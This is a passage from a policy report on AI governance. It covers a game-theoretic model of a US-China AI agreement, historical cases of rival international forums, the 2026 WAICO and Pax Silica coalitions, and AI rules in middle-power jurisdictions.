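Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. A state that breaks the agreement therefore gains only if the world avoids a catastrophe and the state then wins. Its expected payoff is the value of winning multiplied by the chances of both, and the agreement holds if this is less than 1:

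U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. The first two terms then multiply to 1.35, so the agreement holds if the cheating state's chance of winning is below 1 / 1.35, or about 0.74. A state would need almost three-to-one odds of victory for cheating to be worthwhile. Fast verification should keep the odds well below that, because the other side could rejoin the race before the cheating state had gained much of a lead.

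The result is sensitive to how much states want to win. If victory is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 0.56, barely above even odds. A higher risk of catastrophe raises the limit, because a state can expect to gain less from a race that may destroy it.

If the risk is high enough, even a state that is certain to beat its rival does better by not cheating. With P(W|D) = 1, the inequality holds whenever P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), which is 33 per cent when U(W) = 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U(W), or 67 per cent, but that does not follow from their inequality. Their formula would also mean that it takes less risk to deter states when winning is more valuable, when it should take more.

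### When one state is far ahead

The two states may start unequal. Aarne and Petrie say that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might join the agreement, and the formula shows when it would. The table gives the expected payoff from racing when victory is worth 1.5. A state joins if that payoff is below 1.

| Chance of winning the race | 10% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk | 40% risk |
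|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 1.28 | 1.14 | 0.86 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning has an expected payoff of 1.08 from racing, so it stays out of the agreement. If the risk is 20 per cent, the payoff falls to 0.96 and the leader joins. The laggard, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, joins in both cases.

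The laggard could also offer the leader concessions to join. At a 10 per cent risk, these would have to raise the leader's payoff from the agreement above 1.08. If a concession lowers the laggard's payoff by as much as it raises the leader's, the laggard could give up 0.1 and keep 0.9, far more than the 0.27 it expects from racing. Better trade terms would be fairly safe, but giving the leader chips or technical talent would increase its chance of winning and make a later betrayal more tempting.

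The leader's choice depends on how much risk its own government believes there is. American officials who dismiss existential risk may put the chance of catastrophe close to zero. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would then expect a payoff of 1.2 from racing, so China would have to offer much more. If evidence persuaded Washington that the risk was above about 17 per cent, it would join an agreement without any concessions.

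The commitment problem remains after the leader joins an agreement. A leader that joins at a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe has reason to leave if its chance of winning later rises from 80 to 95 per cent, because its payoff from racing then rises from 0.96 to 1.14. The agreement therefore has to stop the leader's advantage from growing, or give the leader more as that advantage grows. A sovereignty guarantee alone would not be enough, because the leader could continue to pull ahead.

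### What the model leaves out

The model probably makes agreements look more stable than they are, partly because it treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would probably prefer defeat by other people to destruction by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would get about 1.01 from racing, so it would stay out of the agreement.

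The model also gives a state that is far ahead the same risk of catastrophe as one in a close race. In reality, a leader with a large advantage could use some of its lead to slow down and take more care. This would reduce its risk and make racing more attractive to the state whose membership matters most.

The model has only two players, so it cannot show what happens if a third country develops powerful AI outside the agreement or if allies refuse to help enforce it. It also covers a single agreement rather than several governance centres. The United States and China could both keep such an agreement while each still punishes smaller countries for joining the other's organisations.

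## Whether many forums protect weaker states or serve the strongest

Most states can neither compete with the United States and China in frontier AI nor deter them. Their influence over the rules depends largely on the forums they can join, leave or play off against one another. Some scholars think having many forums mainly helps strong states, which can divide weaker ones and abandon any forum that becomes inconvenient. Others think rival forums give weaker states alternatives, and therefore bargaining power.

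### The case that fragmentation serves the strong

Benvenisti and Downs argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states deliberately keep international law fragmented. Weaker states are numerous and want different things, so they seldom agree on any one issue. Small parties in a national parliament get round this by trading votes (logrolling), but most international bodies deal with only one subject, so their members have little to trade.

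Suppose three small states vote by majority on three proposals, for cheaper computing, more language data and independent safety tests. Each proposal benefits one state by 10 units and harms each of the others by 2. If a separate body considers each proposal, every proposal fails by two votes to one. In a single body, the states could agree to pass all three, and each state would gain 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. A strong state that disliked the proposals could defeat them just by keeping the subjects in separate bodies.

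Fragmentation also makes a powerful state's threat to leave more effective. If a forum starts to favour its weaker members, a powerful state can take the subject to another forum or create a new one. A weak state can leave too, but its absence will matter little to most other members. And because a fragmented system looks accidental, nobody has to answer for its results. Benvenisti and Downs accept that it was partly accidental, since governments created many bodies after 1945 to deal with problems that arose at different times. But Western powers also wanted to shield the new economic institutions from the UN, and did little to carry out the UN Charter's plan for coordinating them.

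Benvenisti and Downs identify four ways powerful states maintain this system. They prefer narrow agreements to broad ones, negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings, give officials and judges little independent authority, and switch forums when a body becomes too responsive to weaker states. Parts of AI governance fit this description. The AI summits have a different host each time, and Pax Silica has no procedure for settling disputes.

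In Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2007), a collection of papers on overlapping institutions, Daniel Drezner argues that one clear rule can restrain a strong state because everybody can see when the state breaks it. If several rules cover the same subject, the state can pick the one that suits it and say that it has complied. Following many rules also takes many specialists. Assigning one official to each of ten AI bodies would be easy for Washington but might take the entire AI staff of a small ministry. Some poor countries hire Western law firms instead, but then they need more money.

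### The case that rival forums help the weak

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe how a dissatisfied coalition can use one international body to challenge another. The coalition may move the subject to an existing body whose rules suit it better, which they call regime shifting, or create a new body. Both differ from forum shopping, in which a government seeks a favourable decision in a particular case rather than a change in the rules for everyone.

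Weaker states can use forum shopping too. Judith Kelley's paper in Alter and Meunier's collection shows how governments choose friendly election observers. After Zimbabwe's disputed 2002 election, a state-controlled newspaper counted 33 foreign teams, of which 24 had approved the vote, and argued that the minority should accept the majority's verdict. The choice of forums protected the rulers of a weak state but did little to protect its voters. Governments could choose friendly AI evaluators in the same way if enough evaluators offered to certify a system.

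A coalition has bargaining power only if it has an outside option, an alternative that would serve its interests and that it can credibly threaten to use. Morse and Keohane think state power largely determines who has one, which supports much of the sceptics' case. But they also describe successes against powerful states. When negotiations on landmines stalled in the 1990s, campaigners and smaller states wrote a separate treaty banning the mines. States signed it in 1997, and it took effect in under two years despite opposition from the United States, China and Russia, though it did not bind those three countries.

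The European Court of Justice had more direct success against the UN Security Council. In 2002 three of the Council's permanent members blocked Sweden's request to take three Swedish citizens off a list of terrorism suspects whose assets every country had to freeze. The European court ruled in 2008 that the EU's version of these sanctions denied people a fair hearing. The court could stop 27 countries from applying the sanctions, so the Council had to respond. It appointed an ombudsperson to review complaints, and in 2011 it made it very hard to overrule her when she recommended removing someone. By 2013 she had helped get 26 people off the list, and the Council had refused only three. Sweden eventually got its three citizens removed after separate talks with the United States, but it took a court with authority over a large bloc to change the procedure for everyone.

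### How patents moved between forums

Patent law provides evidence for both sides. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection in developing countries, but the World Intellectual Property Organization gave each state one vote, and developing countries wanted weaker rules. The United States and its allies moved the subject into world trade talks. The resulting 1994 TRIPS agreement was part of a package, so a country that refused it would also lose the tariff cuts.

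This complicates Benvenisti and Downs's argument, because the strong states won by linking issues, which fragmentation is supposed to stop weaker states from doing. Linking issues helps whoever has more to offer or withhold. In the invented example, the small states benefit from a single forum only because no large state proposes a package of its own.

Developing countries then tried regime shifting themselves. They got the World Health Organization to take up the conflict between patents and public health, and used its statements in trade negotiations. In 2001 they won the Doha Declaration, which affirmed their right to put public health first. Drezner considers this a temporary victory, because the United States later wrote stricter patent rules into separate trade deals. The charity Oxfam concluded in 2006 that "little has changed".

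### Satellites

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries to run a global system. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States about 61 per cent. The Soviet Union would have had about 0.5 per cent had it joined, according to the CIA's declassified memorandum *Intersputnik* (1972). Later members could together hold at most 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below half. But important decisions also needed some allied votes, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains.

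The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat because it objected to the voting rule, to the aim of a single global system and to a membership rule that excluded China, North Korea, North Vietnam and East Germany. It proposed a rival, Intersputnik, in which every state would have one vote. Soviet diplomats presented the plan at the UN in August 1968 and almost immediately had to explain the invasion of Czechoslovakia, one of the plan's sponsors. The founders signed the agreement in Moscow on 15 November 1971 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement on the establishment of the "Intersputnik" international system*, 1973). Six months later Intersputnik had nine members, all communist, and Intelsat had 83. Equal votes gave Intersputnik's other members little influence, because only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites.

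The United States did not try to destroy Intersputnik. The CIA expected it to remain a regional system, partly because its first satellites would cover mainly the northern hemisphere. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to run their emergency hotline through both systems, and each planned a ground station that could use the other's satellites.

Washington was less tolerant of competition from its allies. France wanted Intelsat to become a coordinator of three regional systems, according to a declassified American document in the National Archives. France and West Germany also built two Symphonie satellites to compete with Intelsat, but Europe had no working rocket to launch them. NASA launched them in 1974 and 1975 on condition that nobody used them commercially, which ended the plan, as Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* recounts.

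The allies did better inside Intelsat. The United States wanted to get started quickly, so in 1964 it promised to renegotiate the terms later, when everyone expected its technical lead to be smaller. New agreements in 1973 capped the US vote at 40 per cent and set out a procedure for approving separate systems. By the 1980s, European and Arab regional systems were competing with Intelsat.

Intelsat lasted 37 years before its members privatised it in 2001. Intersputnik survived the Soviet Union's collapse by becoming more commercial. It had 25 members in 2024, according to Wikipedia, although Ukraine, Czechia and Poland have since moved to leave. It now sends observers to the assembly of Intelsat's successor organisation. Some small states used both systems. The United Nations Treaty Series shows that communist Vietnam declared in 1978 that it would stay in Intelsat, and it later joined Intersputnik.

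### Nuclear technology

The inequality was even greater in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. That June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activity. Under the plan, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and would not give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet consent.

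Governments instead created several bodies with narrower tasks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to military use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted the agency's inspections. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The next year, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. Because the group was separate from the treaty, it could include France, a major exporter that had not joined the treaty at the time.

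The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 48 members by 2013. Its rules affect every country that wants to buy nuclear technology, but most buyers have no vote. This is strong evidence for the sceptics' view that many forums serve the strongest states, although Morse and Keohane cite the political scientist Joseph Nye's view that the group's founders meant to strengthen the existing system. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its main condition. But the group decides by consensus, so the United States could not control it completely, and China blocked India's 2016 application to join.

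The United States also created a new forum to get round limits on searching ships. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a vessel carrying North Korean missiles, but had to release it because nobody had the legal right to seize the cargo. Changing the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was impractical, partly because the US Senate had never ratified it. So in 2003 the United States and ten partners set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement that encourages countries to sign agreements letting others board their ships. More than 100 states had joined by 2012, but China, India, Brazil and South Africa had not.

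Weaker states created a rival treaty in 2017, when 122 countries voted for a complete ban on nuclear weapons. The United States urged its allies to stay away. The ban took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The older bodies have lasted beyond the Cold War. The IAEA is nearly seventy years old, and the Suppliers Group is about fifty. However, North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

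### Development finance

*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* (Faude and Parizek, 2020) reports that China had the world's second-largest economy but only 4.45 per cent of the votes at the World Bank. A reform announced in 2010 raised the combined share of developing and former communist countries from 42.60 to 47.19 per cent, which China thought inadequate.

Faude and Parizek argue that established powers did not know how serious China's complaint was, because any government can say it is dissatisfied. Creating the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) was better evidence. If China had only wanted to finance more roads and power stations, it could have put more money into the existing Asian Development Bank at less cost and risk. The AIIB opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members and gave China 26.64 per cent of the votes.

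After the American campaign to keep allies out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) failed, President Obama denied ever having opposed other countries' membership and said America looked forward to working with the bank. As a condition of joining, Western members wanted the AIIB to follow established lending standards, so China used the World Bank's mandate as a template and hired former World Bank staff. By July 2019 other development banks had co-financed 55 per cent of the projects the AIIB had approved. In some projects the AIIB relied on the World Bank to judge whether borrowers had met the conditions.

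Faude and Parizek regard this as successful accommodation but acknowledge that the AIIB adapted more than the World Bank did. China still did fairly well, because it gained a bank in which it can block major decisions. Borrowers gained another lender, though not a very different one. The AIIB had 102 approved members by 2020. In 2022 it suspended business with Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine, although China had not joined Western sanctions. It is almost eleven years old, the youngest of the four second centres.

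### The internet

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) dates from 1865 and gives each member state one vote. But the internet grew out of research funded by the American government, and American contractors kept the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk. In 1997 the ITU supported a plan to give an international group based in Geneva more control over domain names. The US government preferred a private non-profit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ICANN began work in 1998 under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Governments sit on an advisory committee, but ICANN's board can reject their advice.

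Many states disliked American supervision of the system. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, they won only a yearly discussion forum with no power to make rules, much like the Global Dialogue on AI. The dispute returned in 2012 at an ITU conference in Dubai, where 89 of the 144 countries entitled to sign a revised telecommunications treaty signed it. The United States and most of its allies refused, partly because they feared the treaty would give governments more control over the internet.

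The next year Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance, and American supervision of ICANN became harder to defend. In 2014 the United States announced that it would give up its contract with ICANN, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took over. The contract ended in October 2016. Foreign pressure had helped win a real concession, but the ITU did not receive the power that the United States gave up.

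ICANN has lasted 28 years and has shown some independence in a crisis. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked it to disable Russia's internet domains, and ICANN refused two days later. The United States has not abandoned the ITU, and in September 2022 its candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, was elected to lead the union, beating a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Do the centres still exist? | Do they decide for themselves? | Do members comply? | Have they survived a shift in power or a crisis? |
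|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat and Intersputnik | Intersputnik does; Intelsat became a company | Partly; each depended on its leading state's technology | Yes, but the rules asked little | Intersputnik survived the Soviet collapse; Intelsat did not survive commercial competition as a public body |
| IAEA and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes | Mostly; major powers have great influence | Usually; North Korea is the clearest failure | Yes, the end of the Cold War |
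| World Bank and AIIB | Yes | Legally, but the AIIB borrowed many of its standards | Yes, and borrowers want the loans | Only partly tested |
| ICANN and ITU | Yes | ICANN has since 2016, under Californian law; the ITU does within its own field | Yes for domain names; the ITU's members split in 2012 | Yes, the Snowden affair and the war in Ukraine |

The United States destroyed none of these bodies, which is some evidence that a plural order can last. But it founded or helped to found two of the second centres, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and ICANN, so the number of centres is a poor measure of how much protection weaker states have.

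Voting rules help to explain which states set up alternative forums. *Counter-Institutionalization in the Global Governance System* argues that Western states often build parallel forums when the main one gives every state an equal vote. That fits the moves away from the patent organisation and the ITU. The Soviet Union and China built alternatives to bodies with weighted votes, where they had, or would have had, a very small share of the vote. A forum with equal votes may therefore please weaker states but drive away the strongest. Weighting the votes keeps the strongest states in, but it also gives a rising power a reason to leave.

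Weaker states gained most when stronger states needed something from them. Intelsat could not serve a country without a ground station there, and the AIIB needed Western members for credibility. In both cases, prospective members won better terms by negotiating over membership, which fits Morse and Keohane's account of outside options. Having another forum helped buyers of nuclear technology much less, because the main exporters all belonged to the same group.

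### What separates coexistence from absorption

A second centre is safer if it has its own technology. Intersputnik, the Soviet-led satellite network, used Soviet rockets, so Washington could not stop it. The Franco-German Symphonie satellites lost their commercial purpose because they depended on an American launch, which Washington provided only on condition that they not be used commercially. China has its own AI developers and a growing chip industry, so it could sustain a separate centre, but most other members of WAICO could not do so without China.

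A rival patron can supply the technology or money that a centre's members lack. The patron protects the centre from outside pressure but may then control it, as the Soviet Union controlled Intersputnik. The AIIB's Western shareholders gave it some protection against such control, but WAICO lacks that protection.

Coexistence is also easier when the centres can divide the work. Two banks can lend to different projects or share the cost of one dam. The internet's master list is harder to divide, because two conflicting lists could send people to different sites when they typed the same address. ICANN therefore kept the list, while the ITU continued to manage radio frequencies and satellite orbits. In AI, several bodies can easily share the work of training officials, but a worldwide limit on dangerous models is harder to share because a developer could move to whichever centre had the loosest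 limit.

Slow changes in power give institutions time to adjust. The United States and its allies had nine years between Intelsat's first agreement and its permanent one. Faude and Parizek expect accommodation to be less likely when the balance of power is changing or very unequal. The AIIB is an encouraging but partial exception. China was still rising when the banks reached their arrangement, but its rise had taken decades and both sides profited from the same loans.

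### How far the cases apply to AI

Four cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The United States was also the strongest state every time, so the results may reflect American habits more than the behaviour of strong states in general. All four cases are well known partly because at least one body in each succeeded. No one can observe what weaker states would have won from a single body with the same membership.

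Private companies have a larger role in AI than they had in the early satellite industry, when the American government controlled the rockets. Forethought points out that companies now own nearly all the specialised chips. Companies can also choose among forums, by supporting whichever standard suits their products or joining voluntary agreements such as the Paris Call. A strong state may therefore find it harder to speak for its whole industry, and a weak state may have to bargain with a company as well as a government.

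AI also develops faster than these institutions did. The AIIB took about fifteen months to open after its first signing ceremony, which was quick for an international bank. By OpenAI's estimate, its agents' success rate on some research tasks doubled between March and October 2026. An agreement on access or testing could be out of date before the body meant to enforce it opened.

Weaker states could benefit because AI models, unlike satellites, can be copied. A government with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and keep running it after falling out with the supplier. This gives it a better outside option than France and West Germany had with their Symphonie satellite. But the option loses value as newer models appear, and the government still needs chips.

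Another difference is that the United States could build satellites without its allies but cannot yet make advanced chips without them. This should give the allies more influence than they had in 1964. However, the United States accepted a smaller vote in Intelsat partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. A government that expected AI to widen its lead would have much less reason to promise its partners better terms later.

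## Whether other states can avoid choosing a side

Most governments have so far avoided choosing between the American and Chinese coalitions by joining neither. China's WAICO had 38 members in November 2026, and 25 countries had signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration by October. One country was in both, so about 130 of the UN's 193 members were in neither.

Counting the AI Opportunity Statement, the looser American text on pro-growth regulation, reduces that number a little. Most of its 35 signatories probably belong to Pax Silica too, but Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reported that Bahrain signed the statement without joining the coalition. Even on the most generous count, at least 100 UN members have signed none of the three texts.

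*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, names 37 of WAICO's 38 members. The table compares those 37 with the signatories of the Pax Silica declaration. The missing member could change a row's count by one.

| Group | WAICO only | Pax Silica only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
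| G20 (21 members, including the EU and African Union) | 5 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| BRICS (10) | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ASEAN (11) | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gulf Cooperation Council (6) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Central Asian states (5) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| African states (54) | 13 | 0 | 0 | 41 |

Members of older groupings have joined different sides. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, but both joined Pax Silica, the American coalition. In Southeast Asia, the Philippines and Singapore are in Pax Silica, while seven of their neighbours are in WAICO. ASEAN has no position on either body.

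SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's members have nearly half of the world's population. By UN population figures, the share is closer to 40 per cent, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

Both coalitions grew quickly in the summer, but WAICO's total stayed the same from August to November, and Pax Silica's stayed the same from August to late October. There is therefore no sign that anyone left.

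### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan also signed the AI Opportunity Statement, according to Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026), so it has signed all three texts. RUSI explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government hopes AI will make the economy more efficient and become an export industry.

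China offered Kazakhstan prestige. At the Shanghai conference in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi and spoke second, ahead of the UN Secretary-General. He said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

The United States offered hardware. In June Kazakhstan signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer that works with Nvidia, for a large site in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. They kept working together after Kazakhstan joined WAICO. On 2 October Firebird's Kazakh company and two partners signed an initial agreement to build a data centre, and Kazakhstan's AI minister plans to have 186 megawatts of capacity running in 2027.

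So Kazakhstan had faced no visible penalty by October. But the site will need many thousands of advanced American chips, and the US government can still refuse to license them. Kazakhstan also holds large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need and the US government wants.

### The draft letter

In mid-August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and the rival framework, which it did not name. The draft, as quoted in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and called signing the Pax Silica declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

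The draft letter had no date, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether officials would change it first. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", and no one has publicly confirmed that it sent the letter. Kazakhstan's membership in both bodies had alarmed officials in Washington, but it still belonged to both two months later. By then, Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, had described growing pressure on it to choose.

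If Washington did send the letter, it would be the clearest evidence so far that the United States rejects pluralism, because it would penalise countries for joining a rival centre. Reuters described the penalty as exclusion from Pax Silica. Although the coalition is non-binding, an expelled country would find it hard to remain one of the "trusted partners" to which Washington offers its technology.

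The letter could also work without any state leaving WAICO, since every recipient except Kazakhstan would only have to stay out. Governments that considered joining and decided against it are hard to count. WAICO may have stopped growing in August because governments feared exclusion, or because those keenest to join had already done so.

Singapore is the best case to watch. China invited it to join WAICO, and the government was still considering the invitation on 9 September, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) reports that Singaporean analysts saw both benefits and risks in joining. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, said membership could give the country more influence over standards if WAICO proved substantive and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher at a Singapore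 policy school, thought it could provide technology that Singapore could not develop alone and reduce its dependence on America. Analysts also warned that America could retaliate with technology sanctions.

China says it opposes making countries choose a side. It gives up little by taking this position, because its camp is newer and weaker and gains even from members that also belong to the other camp.

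Singapore may be able to avoid a yes-or-no answer by becoming an observer. WAICO's Council, its decision-making body, can grant observer status to any non-member state. Pax Silica also has observers, including Canada. An observer can follow the discussions and keep its contacts without making the commitment Washington demanded in its draft.

### How the powers can apply pressure

In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how economic networks give some states power over others. Money, data and components tend to flow through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, the Belgian company SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, cut off many Iranian banks under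 EU sanctions and American pressure.

Farrell and Newman also argue that each use of this power may weaken it, because states that fear losing access to a hub have a reason to build a way round it.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, must therefore know who its customers are, and it could lose its supply of chips by serving Chinese companies. Chinese developers had relied on such data centres to use Nvidia chips without importing them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, one of those developers, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

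Malaysia may remain in WAICO under this rule. But the rule removes one of the most profitable ways to hedge, which is to buy computing hardware from one power and rent it to the other.

| Means of pressure | Who mainly controls it | Example | How a target can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | United States, with help from allies | Kazakhstan's first supercomputer started late while it waited for a licence | Use older or Chinese chips, or rent computing power |
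| Access to frontier models | American companies | In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership | Run open-weight models |
| Critical minerals and components | China | In 2025 China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips | Build new mines and factories, which takes years |
| Market access and tariffs | United States, China and the EU | In 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services | Find other buyers, or retaliate |

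Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars, shows how a third country can get caught between the two powers. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of the company's major decisions because it feared that the owner would move technology and production to China. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's large Chinese plant, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its control in November, after China had begun allowing shipments again.

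Canada gave way faster. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks because of Canada's tax on large digital companies. Two days later, hours before the first payments were due, Canada dropped the tax and the talks resumed.

The United States also offers rewards. One proposal is a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, a Pax Silica member, although its funding is unclear, according to Bureaucracy Times. Partners do not accept every American request. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency responsible for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the coalition, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

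### The delay to the EU's high-risk rules

The EU has the strongest AI law outside the two leading powers, so it matters whether American pressure weakened the law. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems, 16 months later than originally planned, and from 2 August 2028 for others, a delay of 12 months.

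There is good evidence that Washington wanted weaker rules. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had objected to a planned code of practice for general-purpose models. In August Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and restrict exports of American technology and chips to countries with digital taxes or regulations. In November, shortly before the European Commission proposed the delay, the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official who said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act.

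But Europeans had their own reasons to want a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. European standards bodies also had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to use to show compliance, and several governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the law.

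The timing does not distinguish between these causes. In July 2025 the Commission ruled out any pause, and four months later it proposed one. In those four months, Trump made his threat and the EU agreed a trade deal with the United States, but the standards also fell further behind schedule and Draghi made his appeal.

The amendment's content suggests that the EU did not mainly want to satisfy Washington. American officials complained most about the rules for general-purpose models and large online platforms, which fall mainly on American companies. The amendment delayed other rules and left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which had already begun to apply in August 2025. It also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images.

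American pressure may have made it easier to propose delaying the EU's high-risk rules, but the European causes were probably enough to produce the delay. In the Canadian case, Trump made a demand about a specific tax, Canada dropped the tax within days, and the talks resumed. Nobody has published comparable evidence linking American pressure to the delay in the EU. The EU still passes the test of deciding for itself, though by a smaller margin than before, and a country with a smaller market would have found it harder to refuse.

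### How capable states use their position

States with some technical ability may be able to gain influence as well as resist pressure. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them technological swing states and argues that their influence can come from the two powers' distrust of each other. The study develops a theory and compares South Korea, Singapore and India.

Even access to an AI model's parameters may not reveal why it gave a particular output, and companies and governments also have reasons to keep their systems secret. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and records of how developers tested a system. Drug regulators similarly approve medicines on the basis of trials, even when nobody fully understands how a medicine works.

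Tran finds that states use three strategies: they delay commitments and keep ties with both sides, align with one power on some subjects only, or act as intermediaries who bring different rules closer together. Delay is valuable because an early choice could tie a country to technology or standards that later lose out. An intermediary could be useful if the United States and China cannot check each other's claims about AI. A technically competent state that both trust could check the claims for them, or translate one side's rules into terms the other accepts. Running the tests would give that state some authority.

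Events since then support the second strategy better than the third. All three countries have joined Pax Silica, South Korea and Singapore as founders and India in February 2026. India has also signed the San Francisco Declaration. None of the three belonged to WAICO in October. They still trade with China, but a state in one power's security coalition will find it harder to convince the other power that it is neutral.

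A certifier also needs access to what it certifies. Neither power has granted this, so a broker cannot yet verify much. Because Tran chose three unusually capable states, the study provides little evidence on whether Togo or Paraguay could do the same.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules that AI middle powers have written in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction with no frontier developer but enough economic or political weight to affect how others' models are used. The sample includes the EU. Canada and France have well-known developers, Cohere and Mistral, but by outside estimates neither company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the study's threshold for the frontier.

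The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and proposals, and recorded each relevant provision as of 30 July 2026. They looked for duties to assess serious risks, ways to evaluate models, prohibitions, and duties to report incidents. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no such provisions, and asked local experts to check the results.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered at least three of these areas, and eleven covered all four. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and only five jurisdictions had more than one provision in every area. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the bodies that test models lacked the power to act on what they found. Prohibitions dealt with how people use AI nearly four times as often as with what a system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for someone to cause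 harm before they can act.

These countries have therefore not copied American or Chinese rules wholesale, but they have little control over the companies that build the models they use. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of the gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement. Kenya and Nigeria, for instance, are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers.

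The study is a working paper that counts provisions in texts, so it gives a vague promise the same weight as a detailed duty. It does not measure whether anyone obeys the rules, and it leaves out policies on computing power, skills and industry, which many governments consider more urgent. It also cannot show whether weak rules result from foreign pressure, a lack of staff or a deliberate choice. The share of binding provisions still suggests that many of these states would fail the compliance test if their rules began to cost a large developer a lot.

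### Whether middle powers could pool their strength

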